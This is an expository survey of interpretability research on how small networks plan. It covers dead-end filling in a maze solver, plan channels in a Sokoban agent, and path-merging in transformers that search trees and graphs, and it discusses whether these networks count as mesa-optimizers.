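A researcher who later worked on the Sokoban network trained a copy of this maze network on 9×9 mazes, ran it on a 33×33 maze and plotted its output after each of 40 iterations. The images suggested an algorithm called dead-end filling. The network first marks the dead ends as off the route and the two endpoints as on it, and both kinds of mark then spread along the corridors. They spread past a junction only after marks have arrived from all but one of its branches. The network then marks the junction as on the route if one of those branches is, and as off the route otherwise.

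The online post *understanding mesa optimization using toy models* gives a simpler version of the rule. At each step, it discards every square that has only one neighbour left, except for the start and the goal. The steps below apply this version to the small maze above.

1. I has only one neighbour, H, so the rule discards I.
2. H now has only G left, so the rule discards H.
3. G has only E left, so the rule discards G.
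4. E has only B left, so the rule discards E.

B still has two open neighbours, A and C, so the process stops. The remaining squares form the route from the start through A, B, C, D and F to the goal. The process took four steps because the side branch is four squares long. A larger maze would have many side branches, and the rule would fill them all at the same time.

The plots alone are weak evidence for this reading, because they show the outputs for one maze and a different computation could darken the dead ends in the same order. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) ran a much stronger test in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*. They programmed dead-end filling and compared its output with that of Bansal and colleagues' network on 143,000 mazes, many unlike the training mazes. The two outputs matched on 98.8% of the mazes, including some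 where both were wrong.

A network whose outputs match an algorithm's may still store its intermediate results differently. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, ran the same network on 32 small mazes and froze each pixel's activations as soon as its answer stopped changing. The network then solved none of the mazes, although freezing would be harmless in plain dead-end filling, where a square with its final answer needs no more updates. It solved 28 when they froze the activations two iterations later, and all 32 when they waited for four. The activations apparently hold information beyond whether a square is filled, and neighbouring pixels depend on that information for a few more iterations. Zhou and colleagues did not identify what this information is.

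### Mazes with more than one route

Dead-end filling works only if the maze has no loops. There is then exactly one route between any two squares, and every branch off that route leads to a dead end. Suppose we open the wall between A and H in the small maze and call the new square J. The rule still discards I but nothing else, because A, B, E, G, H and J now form a loop in which every square has at least two neighbours. The output therefore contains the route plus a useless detour. Value iteration would handle this maze correctly. It gives B a value of 0.656 and J only 0.531, so the path from A would go through B.

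Knutson and colleagues found that the network, which was trained only on mazes without loops, makes the same mistake. Its accuracy fell rapidly as they added loops to the test mazes. Running it for more than 30 iterations did not help, and the loops stayed in its output.

The network also failed on some mazes that dead-end filling can solve. In training, the start was always at a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues allowed starts with several neighbours, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, and the mistakes were often at or next to the start. The network has therefore learned an approximation of dead-end filling that depends on where the start was placed in training. When the start was at a dead end, it solved every loop-free test maze up to 99×99 when given 3,000 iterations.

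Retraining on mazes with loops, even with only a 1% chance of opening each wall, produced networks that were much more accurate overall. But the new networks were worse at extending to larger mazes, and Knutson and colleagues could no longer match them to a known algorithm.

A very small model can solve mazes without loops. In *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026) trained a model with just 18 weights on solved 30×30 mazes that each have a single route. The model starts with every open square switched on and switches off one dead-end square at each step. It solved every test maze, and the researchers could read this rule directly from its weights. They note that mazes with several routes are harder because the solver has to compute each square's distance from the goal.

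### Do extra iterations help other puzzle solvers?

Since 2025, researchers have built small transformers that solve puzzles by applying the same few layers many times. Two well-known examples are the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), with 27 million parameters, and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), with 7 million. A common test is Maze-Hard, a set of 30×30 mazes that can have several routes, where the model must find the shortest one.

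In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) retrained several of these models on the same data. The recursive models solved 71% to 85% of the Maze-Hard puzzles, compared with 8% for a network without recursion. They also ran their own recursive model for more steps than in training, which helped most with Sudoku and arithmetic puzzles but only a little with mazes.

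Part of the reason may be how answers are scored. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) reports that wrong Sudoku answers often keep changing with further recursion, while wrong maze answers mostly stay the same. Maze-Hard puzzles can have several shortest routes, but only one is counted as correct, so some answers marked wrong are valid and there is nothing for extra steps to correct. A model can also get stuck on an answer that is actually wrong. According to *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026), HRM's hidden state can settle at several points, some of which correspond to false solutions, and it usually stays at the first one it reaches.

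More iterations can also undo a correct answer. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, ran TRM on hard Sudoku puzzles. In one experiment its accuracy peaked at 62.2% and then fell to 58.1% at four times that depth. TRM passes only its newest state to the next iteration, so one bad update can overwrite good work. Li and colleagues' own model, InfiLoop, instead moves its stored state part of the way towards each new candidate:

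new state = old state + g · (candidate − old state).

The step size g is between 0 and 1 and depends on a score that the network learns to give each candidate. InfiLoop reached 90.9% at the depth where TRM had fallen to 58.1%, and 92.7% after about 25,000 layers, roughly fifty times its training depth. So extra iterations kept helping, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

The score works much like an evaluator, although the network was not explicitly trained to evaluate candidates. Its median was 7.25 for candidates that represented a fully correct Sudoku board, 2.75 for those with 20 wrong cells and below zero for those with 33. The average step size was about 0.4 before the network found a solution and 0.91 when it did.

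Training strongly affects whether a network keeps its correct answers through extra iterations. Zhou and colleagues trained looped transformers to follow a table of rules through 32 steps. Models trained to be right only at the last position, after exactly 32 loops, kept 22% of their correct answers at loop 64. A version also trained with random stopping points kept 98%. Learning became less reliable when they added Bansal and colleagues' practice of blocking gradients from reaching earlier iterations. This suggests that the random stopping point is the more useful half of Bansal and colleagues' method, at least in this different architecture.

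Even with suitable training, a looped network's ability to handle longer sequences depends on the task. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) tested looped transformers on repeated calculations with remainders. One type of model extended to longer sequences for every composite divisor tested, but for only one prime divisor.

### Is this search?

Dead-end filling starts with every open square and removes those that cannot be on the route. Unlike a search, it does not explicitly compare alternatives. It keeps no list of routes and does not score routes or squares.

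The network still finds the route that a search would find. Its output marks every square on the route, and later squares affect earlier ones, since B stays connected to C only because C eventually leads to the goal. This makes the process a form of look-ahead whose depth grows with the number of iterations. In a loop-free maze, the network also has no routes to compare, because only one exists.

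The researcher who recognised dead-end filling in the plots concluded that the network is technically a learned optimizer, since the algorithm can connect any two points. The researcher also thought its range of goals was too narrow for it to be much use for studying more capable mesa-optimizers. Calling the network an optimizer is generous, because dead-end filling represents neither candidate routes nor a score and so does not meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition. The algorithm can connect any two points, but the network cannot always do so, as its failures at starts with several neighbours show.

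The second half seems right. A user can move the endpoints, but cannot ask for a route that avoids a certain square or prefers wide corridors. Knutson and colleagues suggest that the failures on loops are a case of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system competently does something other than what its designers intended. In loop-free mazes, the shortest route is also whatever remains after removing dead ends, so training did not distinguish the two goals, much as it did not distinguish doors from red things in Hubinger and colleagues' example. In mazes with loops, the two differ, and the network marks whatever remains after removing dead ends.

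## A recurrent network that plans box pushes in Sokoban

A network that plays Sokoban has to act before its route is finished, and some of its mistakes can't be undone. A maze solver, by contrast, can correct a wrongly marked square at the next iteration because the maze doesn't change while it works.

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player pushes a box by walking into it, and cannot pull a box or push two at once. A box in a corner is stuck because the player cannot get behind it to push it out. If that corner isn't a target, the level can no longer be solved. A box against a long straight wall can slide along the wall but never leave it, so even a push that brings a box nearer to its target can make the level unsolvable.

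Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the network that most later studies examine in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. It is called DRC(3,3) because it has three recurrent layers and runs them three times per move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. The values of one of these numbers across all squares form a channel, which works like a map of the board. The layers are convolutional, like those of the maze solver, and use small filters called kernels to pass information between neighbouring squares. A shortcut also sends summaries of each channel to the whole board.

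The network learned from reward alone, without a transition model, a search procedure or solved examples. In the replication by Taufeeque and colleagues, the agent received 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box pushed onto a target. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. Each level had four boxes on a 10×10 grid whose outer squares were all walls.

The network of Guez and colleagues solved 99% of the ordinary test levels, compared with 84% for a network with a built-in component for simulating the future. The Guez network's performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes, although it had trained on levels with four.

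### Extra time and pacing

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from little data and make good use of extra time. To test the use of extra time, they held the agent still at the start of a level while the network kept running. The agent then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

In the replication, six of these thinking steps raised the solve rate by 4.7%, and more than 16 lowered it slightly. The gain came largely from avoiding greedy moves. Without the extra time, on levels it could solve only with that time, the network pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, often blocking the rest of the level. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) add in *Pacing Outside the Box* that when the network had time to think on these levels, it took longer to place its first three boxes but placed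 the fourth sooner.

The agent sometimes walks in a circle and returns to where it started without touching a box. This gives it more time to plan, though it loses 0.1 points with every step. Most of these cycles begin within the first five steps of a level. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of these early cycles. In another test, the researchers stepped in just before a cycle, at any point in a level, and gave the agent as many thinking steps as the cycle would have taken. This removed 82% of the cycles.

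Some of the cycles could still be accidental. To check, Taufeeque and colleagues trained new versions of the network with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often these agents stood still instead of walking in circles, while the total time they spent on both stayed about the same. Training therefore seems to have rewarded the delay itself.

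These results don't show what the network does with the extra time. One objection to the early results was that extra steps might only let the network extract more complex features from the current board, as a deeper feedforward network would, without looking ahead.

### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan in the activations of a DRC(3,3) network they had trained. They reasoned that a planner for a grid game would store its plan square by square. They trained one probe to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. A second probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square.

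Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square, yet it did far better than a probe that used the board itself. Adding the numbers for the eight surrounding squares hardly improved the probe, so the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

Bush and colleagues watched the plan develop by looking at the predictions for all the squares together. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. In some examples, the network replaced a route that ran into an obstacle with a longer one, or switched the targets of two boxes. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate over the 15 extra runs through the layers. This is some evidence against the sceptical reply, since the features that improve with time are predictions of future pushes.

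To test whether the network uses the plan, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The network normally takes the short route. To steer it onto the long one, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations on the short route, and the probe's direction for the long route's first move to the activations at the square where that route begins. When they edited the last layer, the agent solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of the player levels and 80.6% of the box levels. Adding random directions of similar size had the same effect in 27.8% and 4.1% of them, respectively.

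These levels were simple, and each offered a ready alternative. On standard hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the activations at a single square. Edits to a box's planned direction changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when success required only that at least one of the three other directions work without an obvious deadlock. Edits to the player's planned direction worked in only 7.1% of cases. When the edits stopped, the network usually found a better plan and followed it, so it must keep recomputing its plan during play.

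The box probe predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps ahead. It also helps to explain why the network paces in cycles. When a cycle began, the plan was less accurate than at the same point in other levels. During cycles, the plan grew by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37 at other times.

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether the network forms plans. Without internet access, the agents rediscovered an average of 75.8% of the findings of Bush and colleagues, though the published paper may have been in the training data of their underlying language models. They were better at finding what the network represents than at using those representations to change its behaviour, and they missed that its routes grow from both ends. The study does not add a new account of how the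 network builds its plan.

### Channels that store future pushes

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan can be read without probes. The three layers have 96 channels in total. In 20 of them, a high value on a square means the agent will push a box from that square in the channel's direction. Another 10 do the same for the player's movements, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 path channels. The other 37 mark things such as targets and the next action, or have no clear meaning.

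The researchers measured how much the network depends on each group of channels by erasing the values the group had stored at the previous step and letting the network recompute them from the current board. This removes the memory of a plan but keeps what the network can compute immediately. Erasing the path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the others lowered it by 10.5%. The path group is larger, but erasing a random 37 of its channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

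The researchers also edited the channels in 10,000 recorded positions to make the agent take a different action. Edits to the box-movement channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases, compared with 53.2% for the player's channels. They attribute the lower rate to the player's channels having no effect while the player is pushing a box.

### One box, two routes

The small level below simplifies one of the paper's examples. Walls run below the bottom row and to the right of the last column, and the player has room to move on the other two sides.

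| Box | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| C | wall | D |
| E | F | Target |

The box can go down and then right, or right and then down, and both routes take four pushes. The network chooses between them as follows.

1. Kernels that read the board start the routes at both ends. They activate "push down" and "push right" on the box's square. They also activate "push right" on F and "push down" on D, since either push would put a box on the target.
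2. Other kernels extend each route by a square at a time. "Push down" spreads from the box to C, and "push right" spreads backwards from F to E.
3. The wall below E adds a negative value that stops the downward route from continuing. A weaker set of kernels handles turns, and activates "push right" on E. The two halves now meet, and the stored route is down from the box and C, then right from E and F. The route through A, B and D forms in the same way.
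4. The two routes compete on the box's square, where "push down" and "push right" are both active. Each direction strengthens itself and weakens the others.

A calculation with invented weights shows how this competition can break a tie. Suppose that at each round

new down = 1.2 × down − 0.4 × right,

new right = 1.1 × right − 0.4 × down.

If both start at 0.50, they become 0.40 and 0.35 after one round, 0.34 and 0.23 after two, and 0.34 and about zero after four. In the real network, "push down" also has the slightly stronger connection to itself, and it won in the paper's example. When the researchers removed the kernels connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active.

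The player's channels then copy the winning route, shifted by one square because the player has to stand behind the box. They also extend a path from the player to the square behind the box. Other channels select the action on the player's current square and send it to the output. After the push, kernels that detect the box in its new position erase the completed part of the plan.

The researchers found the same kinds of channels and extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points. Most of them also had the competition between directions. This competition had appeared in the main network after 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total.

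### Backing out of a dead end

The extension kernels can also undo a route. In a 20×20 level, the network extended a route backwards from the target to a junction, where the route could continue straight or turn. The kernels for going straight are stronger, so the route continued straight, turned at a wall and then hit another wall.

The square at that second wall took on a strongly negative value. The kernels that normally extend routes forwards carried this value back along the route to the junction. There, the "straight on" direction weakened and the turn became active, and the new route eventually joined the one growing from the box.

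Taufeeque and colleagues then forced the value at the wall to be positive. The network planned a route straight through the wall instead of backtracking. They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had faded next to a square with a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant pushes, and 48.9% of cases in channels for pushes within about ten steps. They expected the lower figure because negative values in the short-term channels also come from the competition between directions.

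This is the best evidence that extra time does more than deepen feature extraction. It does deepen it, since the network only applies the same filters again. But the features these filters compute are future pushes, and a blocked push at one end of a route changes the choice at the other. Bush and colleagues also found signs of a plan in a feedforward network trained on Sokoban, so deeper feature extraction and look-ahead need not be alternatives.

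### Stretching the plan to a larger board

The network was trained only on 10×10 boards. On a 40×40 version of the level with the dead end, its routes faded after 10 to 15 squares and it failed. If the extension kernels build the routes, strengthening the kernels should make them longer.

Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the stored state by 1.2, with no further training. The routes then held together for longer, and the network solved the 40×40 level. The same change let it solve zigzag levels of up to 25×25, where it had previously failed above 15×15. (The paper's main text gives a factor of 1.4, but its appendix reports success with 1.2 and shows that at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop while other activations changed chaotically.)

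The network's normal output layer accepts only 10×10 boards, so for these tests the researchers replaced it with a probe that reads the next action. With that probe and the original kernels, the network had solved only 64 of 484 published levels larger than 10×10 in both dimensions in an earlier test. Its method of extending routes works on boards it never trained on, but this does not make it a general Sokoban solver.

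### How it differs from a textbook search

A textbook search such as A* works with states of the whole puzzle, each giving the position of the player and of every box. Each push leads to a new state. A puzzle with four boxes and 64 open squares has about 38 million possible states. A* records the states it has reached, estimates how far each is from a solution and expands the most promising.

The Sokoban network does not appear to store such states. It has a map of pushes, in which each entry gives a direction for a square but not where the other boxes will be when the push takes place. This makes the plan compact and lets the same kernels extend routes for all four boxes at once. However, it leaves out information about how boxes get in each other's way, which is largely why Sokoban is hard.

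The map contains some information about the order of pushes. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a short-term channel stores the first push and a long-term channel stores the second. Once the agent has made the first push, the second push moves into the short-term channel. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain how the network determines when to switch.

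A* also adds up the cost of each route, whereas the Sokoban network normally selects short routes only because they connect sooner. The researchers showed this by starting the network with two unfinished routes already in its hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both routes had two squares left to reach the target, the network selected the longer one, which arrived with a higher activation. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, it selected the shorter.

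Like dead-end filling in the maze network, this method repeats a local rule until a route emerges. But the Sokoban network is closer to search because it can represent two routes for the same box and select one.

### The dispute over mesa-optimization

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, and call it a "concrete example" in their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*. They argue that it plans internally and that its path channels act as an evaluator. Targets add positive values, obstacles add negative ones, and the competition between routes favours the one with the higher value. They also point out that this evaluator differs from the training reward, which penalizes every step, because the activations do not measure a route's length. The difference seems harmless here, but it is the kind of mismatch between learned and trained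 objectives that Hubinger and colleagues warned about.

The group's 2024 paper had instead concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate and compare several plans. A probe had failed to find a value for each plan, and the thinking time the network needed on a level was unrelated to the number of states A* had to expand.

The later work overturns part of that conclusion, since it shows two routes active at once and a mechanism that chooses between them. The evidence for an evaluator is weaker, because a route's activation depends only partly on whether the route reaches a target and avoids walls. It also depends on how straight the route is and on a built-in preference for some directions. The slides describe this activation as "sort of a value function".

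To pass Bush and colleagues' easier test, an agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences and act on them. The network probably passes, if giving up a blocked route counts as evaluating it. Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires an explicitly represented objective. The nearest candidate is a group of channels that mark the targets, but these show where boxes could go and do not score a finished arrangement.

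One result from the 2024 experiments also counts against a separate goal that directs the planning. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited the activations that predicted which target the agent would fill next, its behaviour changed as intended in only 4.6% of cases, compared with 49.3% when they edited those that predicted the direction of a box. The choice of target may therefore depend mostly on which route connects first. On this evidence, the network searches for routes in a loose sense, but it is doubtful that it has an objective of the kind the definition requires.

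## Transformers that search trees and graphs in a fixed number of layers

The Sokoban network can extend a plan for as long as it keeps running. A transformer can't do this within a forward pass, because each layer runs only once. To look ahead, it must carry out the steps in successive layers or work on many steps at once at different positions in the input. Small transformers that find paths through trees and graphs do both.

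### How much one pass can do in sequence

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put an upper limit on the sequential work in a forward pass. They count elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, along the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. For Gemma 3 27B, a language model from Google, the chain has at most

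11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

operations, where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum text length this comes to 11,662. One step of a plan may take many such operations, so the figure does not show how many steps ahead the model can look. But the formula does show that doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to the chain. In a recurrent network that passes a state from each token to the next, the limit grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

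Graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path joins two nodes, seems sequential but can be solved largely in parallel. Following edges one at a time takes as many steps as the path has edges. Joining short paths into longer ones is much faster, since two paths of four edges that meet make a path of eight. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer with d layers can solve connectivity on any graph with up to 2^((d − 20)/2) nodes, which is 1,024 nodes for 40 layers and about a million for 60. A much faster method probably doesn't exist. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) discusses a widely used conjecture that the number of parallel rounds must grow at least with the logarithm of the number of nodes.

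### Climbing a tree from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters on trees of 16 nodes. The input lists the tree's 15 edges as parent-child pairs, then names a goal and the root. The goal is always a leaf, a node without children. The network outputs the path from the root to the goal, one node per forward pass. It got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 trees not in its training data.

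One of the trees in the paper has two branches:

- 9 → 1 → 5 → 13 → 15 → 0 → 6 → 12 → 10 → 11
- 9 → 7 → 8 → 14 → 4 → 3 → 2

The root is 9 and the goal is 11, nine edges away. The only real choice is the first one, between 1 and 7. Working down from the root would require exploring both branches, but working up from the goal involves no choices because each node has only one parent. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) says that, for trees in general, finding the path from root to goal requires first finding the path from goal to root.

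The network does this as follows.

1. In layer 1, attention copies each edge's parent to the position of its child, so that one position holds the whole edge. It also copies the goal, 11, to the last position of the input, where the network produces its answer.
2. In layer 2, attention at the last position finds the edge whose child is 11 and copies the parent, 10. Layer 3 does the same for 10 and adds 12, and layer 4 adds 6.
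3. Meanwhile, the same layers climb from other nodes at other positions. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. They are commas and other tokens whose own content the network no longer needs. Suppose one register starts from 6 and another from 13. After layer 4, one holds the sub-path 6, 0, 15, 13 and the other holds 13, 5, 1, 9.
4. In layers 5 and 6, the last position merges these sub-paths with its own. Its path ends at 6, where one register's sub-path begins, and that sub-path ends at 13, where the other begins. The merged path runs from the goal to the root and passes through 1 just before the root, so the network outputs 1.

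The registers' starting nodes in this example are illustrative. Without registers, layers 2 to 6 could climb only five edges, to node 15, which is four edges below the root.

The goal comes after the list of edges, and attention in this network reaches only earlier tokens, so registers within the list start climbing without information about the goal. Their starting nodes depend mostly on their positions. For example, the register at position 36 usually starts from node 6, unless that node is a leaf or has not yet appeared. Some of the sub-paths are therefore useless, and the useful ones sometimes leave a gap.

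The network then falls back on a heuristic that favours children of the current node that are not leaves. In the last two layers, each edge raises the score of its parent and lowers the score of its child, except for edges leaving the current node, which have no effect. For a node in the middle of a branch, the increases and decreases roughly cancel out, while most leaves only have their scores lowered. A child of the current node that has children of its own gets a higher score, because the edge from the current node doesn't lower it.

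This heuristic makes sense when the goal is far away, since a child that is a leaf must then be a dead end. It does not help at the root of the example tree, where 1 and 7 both have children. It often helps on long paths, because a long path through a 16-node tree leaves few nodes for other branches.

### Testing the account of the climb

Brinkmann and colleagues tested the climb with causal scrubbing, a stricter form of activation patching. If attention in layer 3 writes the node two edges above the goal, then its output for the example tree should be interchangeable with its output for any other tree that has node 12 in that place. They made such swaps in every layer and measured how much of the network's performance survived, on a scale where 0% is a model that gives every token the same score and 100% is the unaltered network.

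For goals up to five edges away, nearly 100% remained. For more distant goals, swaps in the first four layers still did little harm, but swaps in the last two made the network give wrong answers with high confidence. Attention in those two layers must therefore do something other than move up one more edge.

Other experiments support merging as part of the explanation. The researchers replaced the registers' activations after layer 4 with activations from another tree. This had no effect for goals up to four edges away and very little for goals at five, but a large effect beyond that. The registers did not fully determine the answer even on long paths, which fits with the network also using the leaf heuristic. In another round of scrubbing, the researchers kept the information that the last two layers read from the edges and registers. The network then retained most of its performance at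 all path lengths, though this is a weaker test because it leaves intact the activations that the simple climb could not explain.

The network trained on edges in random order, but the analysis covers only inputs that list them from the leaves up to the root. Brinkmann and colleagues report preliminary signs of similar mechanisms for other orders.

### Merging sets of reachable nodes

Each node in a tree has at most one parent, so there is only one way to climb toward the root. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, 2024) used directed graphs without cycles, where a node can have several parents as well as several children. Given a start and a goal, their network outputs the next node on a path between them.

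They found that the network stores a set of reachable nodes at each node's position and enlarges these sets by merging them. Consider a chain of nine nodes, A → B → C → D → E → F → G → H → I. In the ideal case, the set stored at A grows like this:

| After layer | Merges with the set at | Farthest node in A's set | Steps from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | B | 1 |
| 2 | B | C | 2 |
| 3 | C | E | 4 |
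| 4 | E | I | 8 |

The reach can double with each layer because C's set grows alongside A's. In the tree network, by contrast, a single position climbs only one edge per layer until it merges with a register. Path merging happens at every node in the graph at once, even those irrelevant to the route. The network could also run it in reverse, storing for each node the nodes that can reach it.

To check this account, Saparov and colleagues altered individual attention weights to find which ones affected the output, then altered nodes and positions in the input to find what information those weights depended on. They counted an input as explained if an unbroken series of merges carried information to the output from every node on the path. The account explained almost all of the inputs they examined in the trained networks, but it did not fit an untrained one. They acknowledge that the network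 may also be using heuristics they did not detect, because their method discards any attention operation that doesn't fit the account.

The trained networks did not always achieve the doubling. Many merges combined sets smaller than the largest available, probably because the networks had more layers than their training problems required. A network trained on problems of up to 12 steps also solved problems of 13 and 14 steps, but none longer.

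Whether a network reliably learned path merging depended on its training graphs. Search in simple random graphs usually requires looking only one or two steps ahead, and a network trained on them did poorly on five-step problems. Saparov and colleagues then built a training set with equal numbers of problems at each depth and removed features that would reward shortcuts. A network with the same architecture performed almost perfectly after training on this set.

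Even with balanced data, networks had more difficulty learning to search larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues trained an eight-layer network 14 times for each maximum graph size, and the share of successful runs fell towards zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger models reached a partial solution sooner, but a model's size had no clear relation to the amount of training it needed to reach the full one. Letting the network write out its search step by step reduced the number of layers needed, but larger graphs remained difficult. All these models were small, and the researchers do not rule out that much larger ones would learn to search.

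### What the layers allow and what training finds

In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved how far ahead a transformer with hand-chosen weights could look during depth-first search, which follows one branch until it ends, then backs up and tries the next. The transformer writes out each move as a token. With look-ahead L, it first checks whether the goal is within L − 1 steps of any unvisited child of the current node. If so, it moves to such a child. Otherwise, it follows the ordinary rule of taking the first unvisited child, or backing up if there is none.

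For every k of 3 or more, a transformer with k layers can carry out this procedure with

L = 1 + 2^(k − 3).

| Layers (k) | Look-ahead horizon (L) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 9 |
| 10 | 129 |

In the proof's construction, layer 1 stores the edges and layer 2 collects the nodes one step from each node. Each of the next k − 3 layers doubles that distance, and the last layer selects the move. The 1 in the formula is the step from the current node to its child.

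The theorem does not guarantee the shortest path, because the check only establishes whether the goal is within range of a child. If the goal is 200 steps away, a ten-layer network's look-ahead does not help until the ordinary rule brings the search within 129 steps. Ma and Sojoudi therefore do not claim that extra layers shorten the whole search in the worst case. The width of their network also grows with the number of nodes.

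The longer horizons are so far only a result about what transformers can express, because the theorem doesn't show that training would find these weights. Ma and Sojoudi prove a learning result only for a two-layer network that performs ordinary depth-first search, with its first layer fixed in advance and its training examples carefully chosen.

Training can miss a solution that the network could express, even for a very simple task. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), Huang, Zhou and colleagues used graphs in which two separate branches leave a start node and only one leads to the goal. With branches of five nodes, counting the start, transformers trained to predict the next token chose the right branch 50% of the time, no better than guessing, however much data they had. During training the network receives the correct path so far, so after the first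 step it can predict each node by following the only edge available. It can therefore get most of its predictions right without learning anything about how to choose a branch.

Huang and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to predict the next two tokens at once, and its accuracy rose to 100%. They proved that, in a simplified two-layer version, predicting the extra token trains the first layer to attend to the goal, and that the second layer can then trace the path backwards. The network still produced one token at a time when tested, so the improvement came from training.

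How far ahead a transformer learns to look also depends on the mix of difficulties in its training problems. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained small transformers on problems of a single depth, and these learned to look three steps ahead but not four. Saparov and colleagues trained their networks on easy and hard problems together, and those learned to look much further ahead.

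### An algorithm and a heuristic in the same weights

Training can also produce a network that mixes an algorithm with a shortcut. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, found this in networks trained to decide which pairs of nodes in a graph are connected.

The input is a matrix A with a row and a column for each node. An entry is 1 if an edge joins the two nodes or if they are the same node, and 0 otherwise. The entry for two nodes in Aᵐ is positive exactly when they are at most m steps apart. In the simplified transformer that Ye and colleagues analyse, each layer can multiply three copies of its input together, so L layers can connect nodes up to 3^L steps apart. They also proved that no choice of non-negative weights can handle every graph with longer distances.

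The heuristic ignores paths and counts edges. In a typical random graph, two nodes that each have many neighbours are probably connected, so multiplying their numbers of neighbours gives a reasonable guess. The weights of the trained networks split approximately into a part that computes powers of A and a part that computes such products. In a simplified form, the score for nodes i and j is

score(i, j) = a · (A²)ᵢⱼ + b · dᵢdⱼ,

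where dᵢ is the sum of row i, and a and b are the strengths of the algorithm and the heuristic. The network predicts a connection when the score is positive.

In a graph of two separate triangles, every row of A sums to 3. Two nodes score 3a + 9b if they are in the same triangle and 9b if they are in different triangles. The network is right about every pair if b is zero, but any positive b makes it wrongly connect the triangles.

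Whether training strengthens the heuristic depends on the graphs. When two connected nodes are too far apart for the algorithm to link them, only the heuristic can raise their score, so training increases b. Disconnected graphs have the opposite effect, because the heuristic links nodes that have no path between them. In a one-layer network trained on random graphs of eight nodes, the algorithm and heuristic parts of the weights both grew for roughly the first 200 of 10,000 training steps. After that, the algorithm's share of the weights kept rising while the heuristic's fell.

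When Ye and colleagues removed every training graph with distances beyond the network's range, the algorithm's share of the weights rose to nearly 100%. When they varied the proportion of these graphs, a few did no harm, and the network remained perfect on a test with two separate chains as long as the algorithm made up more than about 90% of the weights. Training only on graphs with very short distances also caused failures, because the network did not learn to use its full range.

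The same remedy worked for a standard two-layer transformer. After training on random graphs of 20 nodes, it was almost perfect on new random graphs but got nearly every test graph with two separate ten-node chains wrong, even though two layers can handle the chains' maximum distance of nine. When trained only on graphs with distances up to nine, it solved them. Removing the hardest examples therefore helped the network generalize, whereas Saparov and colleagues had to add hard examples to random graphs that were mostly too easy. Both results suggest that training works best when it includes problems up to the limit of what the layers can compute and few beyond it.

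Repeating the layers, as the maze networks do, extends the range by a limited amount. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) trained a repeated attention block on graph connectivity and found that using more repetitions than in training helps only up to a certain number.

### When matching steps amount to search

The tree network finds the parent of node 11 in a single matching step. Repeating this step climbs the tree and produces nodes on the future path, which the network uses to choose its next output, so the climb counts as look-ahead. It is harder to call it a search, because the climb never has to compare alternatives. Ma and Sojoudi similarly describe path-finding in trees as a task that hardly needs genuine search. The registers do produce several sub-paths, but the network selects among them by whether their ends meet, without judging which is better.

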